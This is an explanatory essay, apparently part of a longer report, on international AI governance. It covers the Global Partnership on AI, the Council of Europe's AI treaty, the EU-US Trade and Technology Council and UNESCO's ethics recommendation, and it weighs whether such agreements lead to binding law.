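| UNESCO Recommendation, November 2021 | All 193 UNESCO members, including China but not the United States | Put it before their national authorities and report on progress | Advice, including on research and development |

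Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2018, as a body somewhat like the panel that advises governments on climate science. The Trump administration held back because it feared a push for heavy regulation, then joined in 2020 and presented the partnership as a way for democracies to counter China. The partnership began work on 15 June that year, four days after OpenAI opened GPT-3 to selected customers. Experts from universities, companies and elsewhere studied responsible AI, data, the future of work, commercial uses of AI, and how AI could help in the pandemic. The UK government put £1 million into the partnership's research on data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it concerns.

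A developer could send staff to the partnership's meetings and otherwise ignore it. Its experts later considered general models, and in 2023 one group proposed banning the release of any text-generating model without a tool that could reliably detect its output. The final EU AI Act contains a related requirement that providers mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. The partnership merged with the OECD's own work on AI in 2024.

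### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. In December 2020 its committee on AI completed a study of whether a new legal instrument was needed. The committee found that existing human rights law applied to AI but left gaps, for example on transparency and human control. It recommended a mix of binding and non-binding texts, based on nine principles including human dignity, democracy and the prevention of harm.

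Governments adopted the resulting treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, in May 2024. Britain, the United States, the EU and Israel were among the first to sign, on 5 September. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and signing alone does not bind a country to it.

Countries that ratify the treaty must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must have ways to assess and reduce the risks. For private companies, they can either apply the treaty's duties directly or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise with American negotiators, who had wanted to leave companies out. A government could probably meet this requirement with existing laws, so a frontier developer might notice no difference.

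Like the EU's law, the treaty leaves out research on systems that are not yet in use, and this exclusion matters more now than it did when governments signed the treaty. The treaty does apply if the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it might cover a test in which a model breaks into someone else's computers and reads private data. Even then, the duty would fall on the country, and a laboratory would only have to follow whatever law the country had passed.

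### Pittsburgh and Paris

The Trade and Technology Council first met in Pittsburgh on 29 September 2021, a week after Britain published its AI strategy. President Biden and EU leaders had set it up that June, partly to repair relations after Trump's first term. On AI, the two sides promised to support trustworthy systems, criticised social scoring by authoritarian governments, and agreed to study AI's effects on jobs and ways of measuring AI risks. Each side also said it would keep its freedom to regulate, so the council could not oblige Congress to copy the EU's draft AI law or the EU to weaken it.

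The council's results on AI were modest. In December 2022 the two sides published a joint plan on measuring risk, and in 2023 a shared list of AI terms. They turned to generative AI only after ChatGPT, when they discussed a voluntary code of conduct that fed into the code the G7 countries published in October 2023. The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in April 2024, its last before Trump returned to office. Its working group on export controls was more useful, because it gave officials contacts they used to coordinate sanctions on Russia in 2022.

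The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, had more members behind it and wider coverage than the other international agreements. It defined AI systems broadly, as those that process information in a way that "resembles intelligent behaviour", and it addressed everyone involved with them from research onwards. It therefore covered GPT-3 and OpenAI long before any product reached a customer. UNESCO's members agreed that companies should assess the ethical effects of their systems and that people should never hand life-and-death decisions over to AI.

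They also agreed that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China approved this text while operating one of the world's largest camera networks, which suggests that governments risked little by agreeing. Members had to submit the Recommendation to their national authorities within a year and report to UNESCO from time to time, but no court could enforce it. The United States, where OpenAI is based, was not a member at the time. It had left UNESCO in 2018, rejoined in 2023, and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

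### Preparation for law, or a replacement?

Supporters of such texts see them as the first stage of law. Governments that disagree about binding rules can often agree on principles, which then give later legislators a common vocabulary. The clearest example is the Council of Europe, whose study led to a treaty in three and a half years. Both the treaty and the EU's AI Act define an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, which makes it easier for a company to comply in several places.

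Critics reply that principles let a government look busy by announcing agreements and sending experts to meetings, while avoiding the argument with industry that a law would bring. The American decision to join the Global Partnership fits this view fairly well, because the same administration was telling its agencies not to hamper AI with needless rules.

Comparing the members suggests that the agreements made less difference than either side thinks. Britain, the EU and the United States all helped to found the Global Partnership. Only the EU later passed a general AI law, and von der Leyen had promised one almost a year before the partnership existed. China was not in the partnership and finished its binding rules on algorithms within weeks of approving the UNESCO text. Domestic politics explains these outcomes better than the agreements do. The agreements influenced the wording of some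 laws, but there is little sign that they caused or prevented any.

Britain's strategy in 2026 is the best example for the critics' argument. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants common international safeguards before it introduces its own AI law, and hopes to secure them through its G20 presidency in 2027. This partly makes sense, because if every large market required the same tests, a developer could not avoid them by keeping its models out of Britain. But the agreement would have to commit the United States and China to make their own companies comply, and none of the four projects of 2020 and 2021 produced such a commitment.
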